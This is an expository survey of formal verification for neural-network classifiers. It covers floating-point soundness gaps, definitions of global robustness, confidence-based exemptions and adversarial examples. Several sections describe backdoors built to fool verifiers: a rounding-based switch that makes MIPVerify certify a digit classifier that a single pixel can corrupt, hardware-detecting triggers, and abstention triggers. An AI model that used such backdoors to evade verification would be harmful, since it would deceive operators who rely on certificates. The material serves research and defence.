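A neuron often adds hundreds of products, and the order in which it adds them depends on the processor and the software library. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. Most of them give nearly the same result, but to cover the deployed program, a verifier has to either model the one that program uses or allow for all of them.

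Verifiers can protect their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval then always contains the exact result. It also contains the program's result if the program uses the same number format and the same order, because rounding to the nearest value never goes further than rounding down or up. Szász (2025), who studied this problem with Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, shows what happens if the order differs. The example adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in double precision:

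| Order | Program's result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | Exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both intervals contain it. But if the verifier uses the second order and the program uses the first, the program's result lies outside the verifier's interval.

A verifier is *sound* if it never proves anything false, and the example shows that this can mean two things. *Theoretical soundness* means that the bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, while *practical soundness* means that they contain every output the deployed program can produce. The table shows that interval bounds can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. More precise methods don't fix this if they guarantee only that the bounds contain the exact output, because a rounded output can fall outside tighter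 bounds even more easily.

### Networks built to exploit rounding

The first attack of this kind exploited errors in the verifier's arithmetic. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The attack uses a neuron whose largest possible input is ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight such as 10¹⁷. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify rearranges the calculation, rounds away the 1 and calculates that the neuron never switches on. Three different solvers all gave the wrong answer for every one of the 8,500 combinations of settings tested.

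An attacker can hide a suspiciously large weight, such as 10¹⁷, by spreading it over many layers. For ω = 2⁵⁴ and 50 layers, weights of about 2.1 are enough. These networks still fooled all three solvers in more than 90% of cases at this value of ω, and in every case at larger values.

The team then used the neuron as a switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the switch raises the predicted digit by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. This pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never trigger the switch. MIPVerify checked whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors and reported an error rate of 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The true error rate was 100%, because brightening that pixel could change any answer.

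Zombori and colleagues also found a defence that randomly changes every weight by up to one part in a billion. This doesn't affect the network's accuracy, but the two huge weights no longer cancel, and what remains of them is far larger than 1. About half the time, this leaves the switch permanently off. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can now detect the backdoor, and did so for 98.3% of test images. As in smoothed analysis, a little noise removes an exception that depends on exact cancellation. The researchers presented this as a defence against their own attack only, and expected other attacks to follow.

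The attack by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity works even if the verifier makes no arithmetic errors. Their networks contain small calculations that detect the machine they are running on. One is 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Another uses the sum in the table above to detect the order of operations, which may differ between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. Subtracting 2⁵³ from that sum gives 0 in one order and 2 in the other.

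Such a detector can control a switch like the one in the earlier attack, but the trigger is the machine running the network instead of a special pixel. The network then gives normal answers on one machine and wrong ones on another. In exact arithmetic the detectors always output 1 and 2, so even a correct proof about the real-number network covers only the harmless position of the switch.

Szász reports that these backdoors worked in practice and concludes that no existing verifier is sound for floating-point programs. However, Murray's later paper, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), lists several verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution, including DeepPoly. The disagreement is probably partly about what "sound" means, because a verifier can be sound for one kind of arithmetic and still be wrong about a machine that uses another.

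### How often rounding matters in ordinary networks

These attacks show what a malicious designer can do, but false proofs almost always exist for networks that nobody has tampered with, too. Jia and Rinard (2020) give a short argument for this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Each image has a smallest lead, which is the least by which the correct label beats its rivals anywhere in the region around the image. This lead varies continuously from image to image. If it is positive for some images and negative for others, then for any given rounding error, some image in between has a lead that is positive but smaller than that error. A verifier that ignores rounding will declare that image safe.

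Jia and Rinard found such images for networks trained in the usual way to resist small changes. They darkened a photograph or digit until MIPVerify could only just prove it safe, used the verifier to find the most dangerous nearby image, and then made random changes of about one part in five million to that image until the label flipped. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five versions of the software and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

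That is not an estimate of how often rounding matters, because they had searched for images at the very edge of what the verifier would accept. They also tried CROWN, a faster but incomplete verifier. It could not prove any of the darkened digits safe, so the looseness of its bounds protected it. (They could still fool it by building a special network.)

Murray used a different kind of check, based on the *margin*, which is the winning label's lead over a rival. L is an upper bound on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin over every rival is greater than L·ε, all inputs within distance ε get the same label. For example, with a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, which leaves 0.5. L is usually a considerable overestimate, so one might expect the slack to absorb any rounding error.

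For ordinary test images, guarantees proved in exact arithmetic apparently still hold when the network runs in rounded arithmetic. Murray tested three 32-bit networks with a certifier that had been formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. At the usual distances, 0.141 to 0.3, the certifier approved roughly 22,500 of the 30,000 test images. An attack searched for a counterexample to each of these certificates and found none. The search could have missed some, but this is the best evidence available that rounding rarely changes the verdict for ordinary networks of this size. Murray did find false certificates when using specially chosen inputs and tiny distances, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

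With 16-bit numbers, the distances were much larger, from about 0.0004 to 0.009. For comparison, changing one pixel of an ordinary digital image by one brightness level moves the image by about 0.004. The reassuring result for 32-bit networks therefore may not hold for 16-bit ones.

Murray then modified the three networks. In the digit network, Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring values near a million are 1/16 apart, so a hidden value of 3.14159 comes back as 3.125. The network still classified 98.33% of digits correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and L was unchanged because it doesn't depend on added constants. But at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now false. For the modified versions of the other two networks, which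 classify clothing and small photographs, at least 204 and 370 certificates were false, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the total for each network.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. The new condition is

m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where m is the margin that the program actually computes. E₁ is the most that rounding can have changed the margin at the original input, and E₂ is the most it can change the margin at any input within distance ε. The argument needs both because L describes only the exact network. One has to pass from the program to the exact network at the original input, move to the new input, and then pass back to the program.

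To compute these terms, the certifier tracks the rounding error through the network. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, apart from tiny errors near zero. A sum of n products is then off by at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 784 inputs, that factor is about 0.005%. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by a known amount, and it adds rounding error of its own. The bound on a sum holds for every order of addition, so it applies even to a network that detects the order.

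The new check rejected every known false certificate and approved nothing on the modified networks at the usual distances. Its cost is the number of test inputs that it can no longer certify:

| Data | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
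| Particle physics | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, which makes it possible to measure much of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case. The loss for CIFAR-10 is large because its inputs, which are photographs, are much larger relative to the distance being certified, and this produces more rounding error. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class network has the same hidden layers.

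Each check takes a few milliseconds. The alternative Murray tested, the 32-bit version of a verifier called GPUPoly, also accounts for rounding, but on four of five image datasets it could verify the correct label for at most 0.02% of test images.

The certificates assume a network built from plain layers and simple functions such as ReLU, running on a machine that rounds each operation to the nearest value. They don't cover special hardware that merges several operations into one. A proof checker has verified the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certifies nothing. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, n times u is 1.5, so the error bound is larger than the quantities being added.

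### Verifying the rounded program, or avoiding rounding

A complete verifier can also take rounding into account. It requires a neuron's output to lie within a small interval around a certain sum, rather than to equal the sum, and makes the interval wide enough for any rounding error. The solver must also round its own results in the safe direction. FMIPVerify, a 2024 verifier, takes this approach, combining mixed-integer programming with intervals. Murray notes that its designers tested it on images of only 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of the ones in the table. Jia and Rinard add that such a proof depends on how the program does its calculations, so switching to a faster algorithm or a less precise chip can invalidate it.

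Solving the problem in exact fractions would remove the solver's errors, but the result would apply only to a program that also calculates exactly. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

Another approach is to verify the program's source code, which specifies the number format and order of operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such problems. Of the tools that gave no wrong answers, ESBMC solved the most, 162, and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but reported 121 errors that did not exist. More seriously, PeSCo declared 10 faulty programs correct in one configuration and 27 in another.

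It may be easier to change the network so that rounding cannot affect its output. Whole-number addition is exact in any order as long as the numbers don't become too large for the format. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, verify networks that run entirely in whole-number arithmetic, using an encoding that matches the processor bit by bit.

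Jia and Rinard suggest a similar scheme for floating-point machines. If all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. Rounding the machine's sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 then recovers the exact value as long as the machine's error is less than 1/512, but someone still has to show that the error is always that small. Restricting the weights and outputs also changes the network, so it may give different answers from the original. For example, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, found that an 8-bit version of an aircraft collision-avoidance network could predict flight paths more than 13 miles from those of the original.

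Their own system avoids such disagreements. They compute the highest confidence at which a coarse network can disagree with the original. When the coarse network's confidence is higher than that, the system uses its answer. Otherwise, it uses a more precise network. This reduces computation by a factor of 3.8 on average, and the system provably gives the same label as the original for every input.

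### Writing the machine into the specification

The theorem behind that system guarantees agreement only with the exact network, because Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define the original "floating-point network" as one whose weights and outputs are real numbers. A 32-bit program might still give a different label when two scores are nearly tied. According to Murray, well-known verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou also assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between soundness in theory and in practice.

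Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state what they require of the program that runs the network. For one of Murray's certificates, the full statement would be roughly that the label stays the same for every 32-bit image within distance 0.3, provided that the program uses these exact weights in 32-bit arithmetic, rounds each operation to the nearest value, does not replace very small numbers with zero, and computes each neuron as a plain sum of products, in any order. A verifier that assumes a particular order would have to name it, which in practice may mean naming the processor and library version.

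The library can change the algorithm used for a calculation without changing the network. Jia and Rinard's attack succeeded in 9 of 64 cases with one method of calculation on a graphics processor, and in 32 of 64 with a faster method on the same processor. An operator who installs an update or rents cheaper hardware can therefore move a network outside its guarantee without knowing it. If the network comes from an untrusted supplier, it may contain a backdoor that the operator's choice of machine triggers.

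Operators can check some of these conditions with test calculations similar to those in the environment-detecting networks. Murray did this for TensorFlow, a widely used library, by running single additions and multiplications and comparing the results with correctly rounded ones. In 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, TensorFlow replaced very small numbers with zero and had no supported way to turn this off. Murray worked out the slightly larger error terms needed to account for this, but used different software for the experiments.

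## Robustness everywhere except near the decision boundary

Each of Murray's certificates covers one image and the images close to it. But people will give a classifier images that nobody has certified, and they want to know in advance whether a small change to any of them could flip the answer.

A classifier is locally robust at an input if every input within a distance ε of it gets the same label. It is *globally robust* if this holds at every input, so any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label.

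### Why the definition needs an exception

No useful classifier on a connected input space (one in a single piece) is globally robust. If input a gets "yes" and input b gets "no", we can go from a to b in steps no longer than ε. The label must change at some step, so that step joins two inputs that are within ε of each other but have different labels.

In a connected input space, you can walk from any input to any other in steps smaller than ε. If you can reach an input, you can also reach everything within ε of it, so the reachable inputs form an open set. The unreachable inputs form an open set for the same reason. A connected space can't be split into two non-empty open sets, so you can reach every input. On a walk between two inputs with different labels, the label must change at some step. This is true for any ε above zero, so there are inputs with different labels arbitrarily close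 together, on either side of the *decision boundary*, where the classifier switches from one answer to another.

The parallelogram theorem had a version with no exceptions, but a classifier can be globally robust without exceptions only if it gives every input the same label. For any other classifier, the exceptions include all inputs within ε of the decision boundary as well as those on it.

An earlier definition of global robustness made no exception for decision boundaries, and *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that no network could satisfy it. The paper's method permits boundaries and instead searches for suspicious regions, such as a small area of "yes" outputs surrounded by "no" outputs.

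Whole-number inputs don't avoid the problem if ε allows a move of one unit, because the walk can then go unit by unit. Splitting the inputs by category, such as gender, breaks the walk between categories, but the classifier would still have to give every input within a category the same answer.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid exceptions by requiring instead that the output change by at most δ whenever the input moves by at most ε. This suits cruise control, whose output should not jump when traffic conditions barely change. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that for classifiers, what matters is whether the label changes, and properties of this kind don't capture that. Near the boundary, a tiny change in the scores is enough to change the label.

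### Exempting inputs with low confidence

A classifier with a single input x is enough to compare the proposed exception clauses. It gives "yes" the score x and "no" the score 0, and answers "yes" if x is at least 0. Networks usually turn scores into percentages with the *softmax* function, which here gives the winning label a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)). The confidence is 50% at the boundary (x = 0), 75% when x is about ±1.1, and 95% when x is about ±3.

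In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) require robustness only at inputs whose confidence is above a threshold κ. Every input within ε of such an input must get the same label. With κ = 75%, the example meets this requirement for ε = 1, because x is above 1.0986 for a confident "yes" and stays positive after a shift of 1. It fails for ε = 1.5, because x = 1.1 is a confident "yes" and x = −0.4 is a "no".

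Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) propose a newer version of the clause in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. It exempts more cases, forbidding a change of label only if the network is confident at both inputs. The example now passes with κ = 75% and ε = 1.5, because every confident "yes" is at least 2.19 away from every confident "no". Athavale and colleagues argue that operators often reject uncertain answers anyway. If an operator rejects every answer below 80% confidence, a small change that turns a 95% "dog" into a 60% "cat" does little harm.

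Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the threshold instead of choosing it. They measure confidence as the winning score's lead over the runner-up, which is |x| in the example, and look for the smallest lead above which no allowed change can flip the label. For "yes" and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, because x = 0.5 can fall only to 0, which is still "yes".

The program VHAGaR computes upper and lower bounds on the smallest confidence threshold above which a given change can't cause a given error. In one test, the change was blacking out a 3 by 3 square in the middle of a handwritten digit, and the error was classifying a "2" as a "3". VHAGaR found the exact threshold within its three-hour limit. Testing sampled images suggested a threshold only a third as high, which would have made it seem that far fewer inputs fell outside the guarantee.

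All these clauses are easy to check at run time, because the network computes its confidence along with the label. But the threshold alone doesn't show how many inputs are exempt. Multiplying both scores in the example by 10 changes neither the answers nor the strip within 0.5 of the boundary, but it raises the smallest safe lead from 0.5 to 5 and the softmax confidence at the edge of the strip from 62% to 99.3%. A network with a certified threshold of 60% may therefore exempt more inputs than one with a threshold of 99%.

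### Letting the classifier abstain

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) builds the exception into the classifier by adding an extra output, "don't know". Two inputs within ε of each other must then have the same label unless at least one gets "don't know". If a network outputs "don't know" whenever its confidence is at or below κ, this condition is the same as the 2026 version of the confidence clause.

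A bound on how fast each score can change determines when the classifier abstains. In the example, the "yes" score changes by 1 per unit of x and the "no" score never changes, so the lead changes by at most 1 per unit. For global robustness with ε = 1, the classifier answers only if the winning score leads by more than 0.5, which is half the most the lead can change over a distance of 1. It therefore says "yes" when x is above 0.5, "no" when x is below −0.5, and "don't know" in between.

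Every answered input is locally robust for ε/2, which is enough to keep each "yes" more than ε away from each "no". If a "yes" and a "no" were within ε of each other, the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of both, so the original classifier would have to give it both labels.

This is the margin test from the previous section, without the allowance for rounding, and it adds almost nothing to the running time. The bound on the scores is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. Overestimating the bound is safe but makes the classifier abstain more often. If the bound in the example were 3 instead of 1, the classifier would abstain everywhere from −1.5 to 1.5.

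A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition too. Leino and colleagues discourage this during training by treating "don't know" as a label that is never correct. On handwritten digits, with ε = 1.58, their network gave a correct and certified answer for 63% of test images, a record at the time.

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) show for two-class problems that, no matter which abstention region one chooses, it can improve robustness only if it also worsens performance on unaltered inputs.

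### Restricting the claim to realistic inputs

Many of the inputs near a boundary are meaningless noise that a user may not care about. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) therefore defines robustness only for images from a *generative model*, a network G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. Each label has its own generative model. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of z, every z′ within ε of z produces an image that the classifier labels correctly.

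For the one-dimensional classifier, suppose the model for "yes" produces x = 2 + z, where z follows a standard normal distribution. The label is right when z is at least −2, which has a probability of 97.7%. For the label to stay right even if z falls by ε = 0.5, z must be at least −1.5, which has a probability of 93.3%. The classifier is therefore robust for this label with δ = 6.7%.

This clause gives the frequency of the exceptions but not their location. A user who receives an image can't tell from the definition whether it is an exception, or whether the generative model could have produced it. The frequency also depends on the generative model. Fijalkow and Gupta tested a small digit classifier that was right on 99.79% of ordinary test images. It was right on 98.89% of images from one generative model, but only 92.82% of images from another, whose training data included rotated, sheared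 and shifted digits. Some of the errors may come from the generator, since people could not correctly identify 4 of the 100 generated digits they were shown.

These figures are for correct labels when z is unchanged. Measuring robustness would have required tens of thousands of local proofs, each taking up to a few minutes, so they searched for failures instead. Their attacks took less than a minute to find pairs of nearby z's whose images got different labels.

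One can also directly describe the inputs that a guarantee covers. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) lists constraints on histograms computed from time series, such as a minimum and maximum at each point. Any histogram that meets them all provably gets the label for one type of anomaly. A user can check the constraints without running the network, and the researchers chose them so that most of the training examples would satisfy them. But they obtained such a guarantee for only that type of anomaly.

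### What verifiers have proved

Global robustness is hard to prove because it involves two inputs at once. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues joined two copies of the network and verified the combined network, but they tested networks with at most 50 neurons. Their 2026 program, TwoSafe, also bounds the difference between the two copies at every layer. If a ReLU's inputs in the two copies differ by at most 0.1, its outputs do too. Bounding each output separately between 0 and 1 would allow a difference of 1.

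The table gives the lowest confidence threshold, among those they tried, at which TwoSafe proved each version of the property within two hours:

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Confident at one input | Confident at both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 70% | 60% |
| Human activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
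| Human activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

The activity network identifies activities such as walking and standing from 561 sensor readings, each scaled between −1 and 1. The proofs for this network cover every possible input, which no collection of local proofs could do. The distances are small, however, since 0.01 is only 1/200 of a sensor's range. Below the thresholds in the table, TwoSafe usually ran out of time or memory, so the properties may still hold there. The exception is the activity network with ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 60%, where TwoSafe found two neighbouring inputs that the network labelled differently, both with more than 60% confidence.

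*Logic-gate networks* are easier to verify because they replace neurons with operations such as AND and XOR on single bits, which involve no rounding. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) translate two copies of such a network into one logical formula that is true exactly when a counterexample exists. A standard solver either finds a counterexample or proves there is none. They define confidence as the winning label's share of the output bits that are on. For networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates, they searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which the network is robust, or fair, meaning that changing only a person's gender or ethnicity never changes a confident answer. In the fairness tests, the search finished within eight hours for every network except the larger ones trained on credit data.

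Proofs tend to take longer as the threshold approaches the point where the property fails. For the collision-avoidance network, TwoSafe needed 146 seconds at a threshold of 99% and 6,914 seconds at 60%. Ren and colleagues have sped up local proofs, which verifiers often construct by splitting a problem into cases until each is easy enough to prove. They look for the "verdict boundary", the point in this splitting where cases become provable, which is unrelated to the classifier's decision boundary. Skipping ahead to find it, instead of checking every split in turn, reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

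If a network uses polynomials instead of ReLUs, its decision boundary consists of the zeros of a polynomial, as do the degenerate cases of a geometry theorem. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) measures robustness as the distance from an input to these zeros. Inputs close to the decision boundary are also useful for testing verifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) places inputs just far enough from such a boundary that the whole region around each one provably gets one label, so a verifier that reports a counterexample there must be wrong.

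### Thresholds that no input reaches

If a robustness guarantee covers only inputs above a confidence threshold, a network can satisfy it by never reaching that threshold. Suppose that x in the one-dimensional example is limited to values between −1 and 1. The classifier's confidence then never exceeds 73%, so it is "robust" at a threshold of 75% for every ε, even though its answer changes in the middle of the range. The proof is correct but covers no inputs. Wang's geometry program guarded against the same problem by checking whether the hypotheses forced a leading coefficient to be zero.

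A search for the lowest certified threshold is especially prone to returning one that no input's confidence reaches. It raises the threshold until no counterexamples remain, and none can exist above the network's highest confidence, so the search always finds one.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and divided each numerical feature into at most 20 steps. When they allowed each feature to change by 4 or 5 steps, no valid input reached the certified robustness threshold in any of their networks. The search located the threshold to within 0.05, so there must have been counterexamples with confidence close to the highest these networks can give. Valid inputs did reach the fairness thresholds, as well as some of the robustness thresholds for a version of the task with five income brackets.

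They also point out that Athavale and colleagues did not make this check in 2024. One of the 2024 results looks doubtful for this reason. Athavale and colleagues state that a network trained on German credit data is robust "for all input distances" above a confidence of 75%. Taken literally, this means that if the network rates one applicant a "good risk" with more than 75% confidence, it must rate every applicant a "good risk". The network gives both answers, so the claim can be true only if no input reaches that confidence. However, Athavale and colleagues tested distances only up to 1.0, which may not cover the whole range of every feature, so the guarantee may still apply to some inputs.

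Athavale and colleagues acknowledged that low-confidence networks could be "vacuously safe", but argued that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway. That is true, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the certificate. In 2026 they added a quick check and found sufficiently confident inputs for every network except the collision-avoidance one. The table's two results for that network, which each took nearly two hours to prove, may therefore cover no inputs. A certificate should come with at least one input it covers, and preferably the share of ordinary inputs it covers.

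### What an attacker can still do

Even when a guarantee covers many inputs, an attacker can push some of them into the exempt zone. The abstaining classifier above, with ε = 1, outputs "yes" for every x greater than 0.5. By lowering x by up to 1, an attacker can turn any "yes" with x up to 1.5 into "don't know". *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who train hidden triggers into a network to make it abstain, and stresses that users need a suitable fallback. *Playing it Safe* (2019) suggests that when a self-driving car's classification of an object is uncertain, the car could avoid the object, stop or ask a human to take over. An attacker may want to cause any of these responses.

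An attacker can also push an input out of the exempt zone. At x = −0.4 the same classifier outputs "don't know", but a shift of 1 moves the input to 0.6, where it outputs "yes". The definition allows this because one of the two inputs got no label. The 2026 confidence clause has the same gap. With a threshold of 80%, it prevents a 95% "dog" from becoming a 95% "cat" but allows a 60% "dog" to become a 95% "cat". The 2024 clause forbids these changes because every neighbour of a confident "cat" must also be a "cat". This stricter clause is more useful to someone who sees only the altered image, since a confident answer then guarantees that the original would have received the same label.

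The clauses based on confidence or abstention don't require the answer to be right. If the correct boundary in the example were at 3 instead of 0, the classifier would output "yes" at x = 2 with 88% confidence, and that answer would be robust but wrong. An attacker who wants a wrong answer could look for such an input without having to cross the classifier's boundary.

High confidence doesn't rule out violations of the property either. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues trained a network on data from COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. They found a case where changing the defendant's ethnicity changed the network's answer, even though its confidence was 96.9%. They proved that this never happens above 99.9%, but did not check whether any defendant's data would produce a confidence that high.

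## Low error rates, and failures close to almost every input

A claim such as "correct on 99% of test images" limits how often a classifier fails, but not where. If the inputs were points in the unit square and all the errors lay in one corner, users could avoid the errors by staying away from that corner. In thousands of dimensions, almost every input can be close to an error even if all the errors are in one corner.

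### Improbable errors near every image

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the name *adversarial examples* to inputs that someone has changed slightly to fool a network. They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would give it a chosen wrong label. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an optimizer that balanced the size of the change against the network's score for the wrong label. It found a barely visible change for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

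Random changes did much less harm than deliberate ones. For one small network trained to recognize digits, deliberate changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused errors on every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. About a fifth of the deliberately changed images also fooled a network of a different size, so an attacker can sometimes find inputs that cause failures without access to the system.

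Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability and yet are dense, like the rational numbers. This cannot be literally true of a network whose scores vary continuously, because if the correct label has strictly the highest score at some image, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that image. Murray's certificates describe such balls for thousands of images. An account of adversarial examples therefore needs to explain why these balls are so small.

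Tanay and Griffin, whose rational-number classifier illustrates this idea, doubted that training would scatter errors so densely and proposed a simpler explanation. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The decision boundary must cross the sheet between the classes, but it also extends beyond the sheet and may lie very close to it.

Suppose every real input has x₂ = 0, and the right answer is "yes" at (1, 0) and "no" at (−1, 0). The rule "yes if x₁ + kx₂ > 0" is right on both inputs for every k. The distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is 1/√(1 + k²), so raising k from 0 to 100 tilts the boundary toward the real inputs and cuts the distance from 1 to about 0.01. Accuracy on real inputs stays the same, so measuring it on a test set wouldn't reveal the difference. Tanay and Griffin found that a stronger penalty on large weights during training reduced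 this tilting in linear classifiers.

### One percent of a sphere in 10,000 dimensions

Tilting can explain errors just off the sheet of real inputs. Geometry gives a reason to expect errors on the sheet too, close to most inputs. Suppose inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1, and a classifier's errors fill a *cap*, the part of the sphere beyond some plane. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface is a small disc around a pole, and half of all points are at least 1.27 from the cap.

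On the unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. For large n, each coordinate follows a nearly normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so if the errors fill a cap with 1% of the surface, they are the points whose first coordinate is above about 0.0233. By symmetry, about 99% of all points have a first coordinate above −0.0233, and an increase of at most 0.0465 would put them in the cap. These points therefore lie within roughly 0.047 of an error, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

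No arrangement of the errors makes the average distance to the nearest error larger than a cap does. By the *isoperimetric inequality*, among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap has the smallest share of the sphere within any given distance of it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this to show that the average distance is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions, and a share p of a normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the mean. In 10,000 dimensions, this bound is 0.023 for an error rate of 1% and 0.048 for an error rate of one in a million. An average distance of 0.1 would require an error rate below 10⁻²³.

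Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points. A deliberate search still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. Among 10,000 random points, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

A simpler network helps explain how such rare errors arise. It assigns a point to the inner sphere if α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² is less than 1, where the z's are the point's coordinates along suitably rotated axes. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so this sum is an average of the α's, weighted by the squares. At a random point the weight is spread over all 500 axes, and in an accurate network the average is roughly 0.8. But if α₁ is 1.2, the sum is 1.2 at the point where z₁ = 1 and every other coordinate is zero, so the network misclassifies that point.

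The network has no errors only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, most α values were outside this range, yet 20 million random tests again produced no errors. Training with an unlimited supply of examples did produce an error-free network. When training instead started from an error-free network whose loss could still be reduced, the average loss fell, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps.

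### The general theorem

Mathematicians call this effect *concentration of measure*. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version for any space with a distance and a probability distribution. Let α(b) be the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least one half. A space is concentrated if α(b) is tiny even for small b. The theorem has two parts:

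- If the error rate is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
- If also α(b₂) ≤ γ, at least a share 1 − γ of all inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

To prove the first part, suppose that at least half of all inputs are farther than b₁ from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b₁) of inputs are within b₁ of that half. The error rate is larger than α(b₁), so some error is within b₁ of an input in that half, which contradicts the assumption. The second part follows from applying the definition again to the inputs within b₁ of an error, since the first part shows that they make up more than half of all inputs.

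The theorem applies to any classifier, provided that the inputs follow a concentrated distribution and the error rate is not negligible. It counts an altered input as an error only if the classifier's label is wrong for the altered input itself. Many simple distributions are concentrated. For example, if an input consists of 10,000 independent yes-or-no entries and the error rate is 1%, an attacker can turn 99% of inputs into errors by changing at most 304 entries in each. This calculation relies on the entries being independent, and the pixels of a photograph are far from independent.

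### What measurements on images found

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether image collections are concentrated enough for the theorem to explain real attacks. They looked for a set of images that was as large as a good classifier's error set but close to as few other images as possible. Their program drew boxes or balls around groups of images and adjusted them to keep the set's neighbourhood small. They compared the result with the best robust networks of the time:

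| Images and allowed change | Share in the set | Share within reach of the set | Robust network's error rate | Its error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| Handwritten digits, total distance 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 per pixel | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

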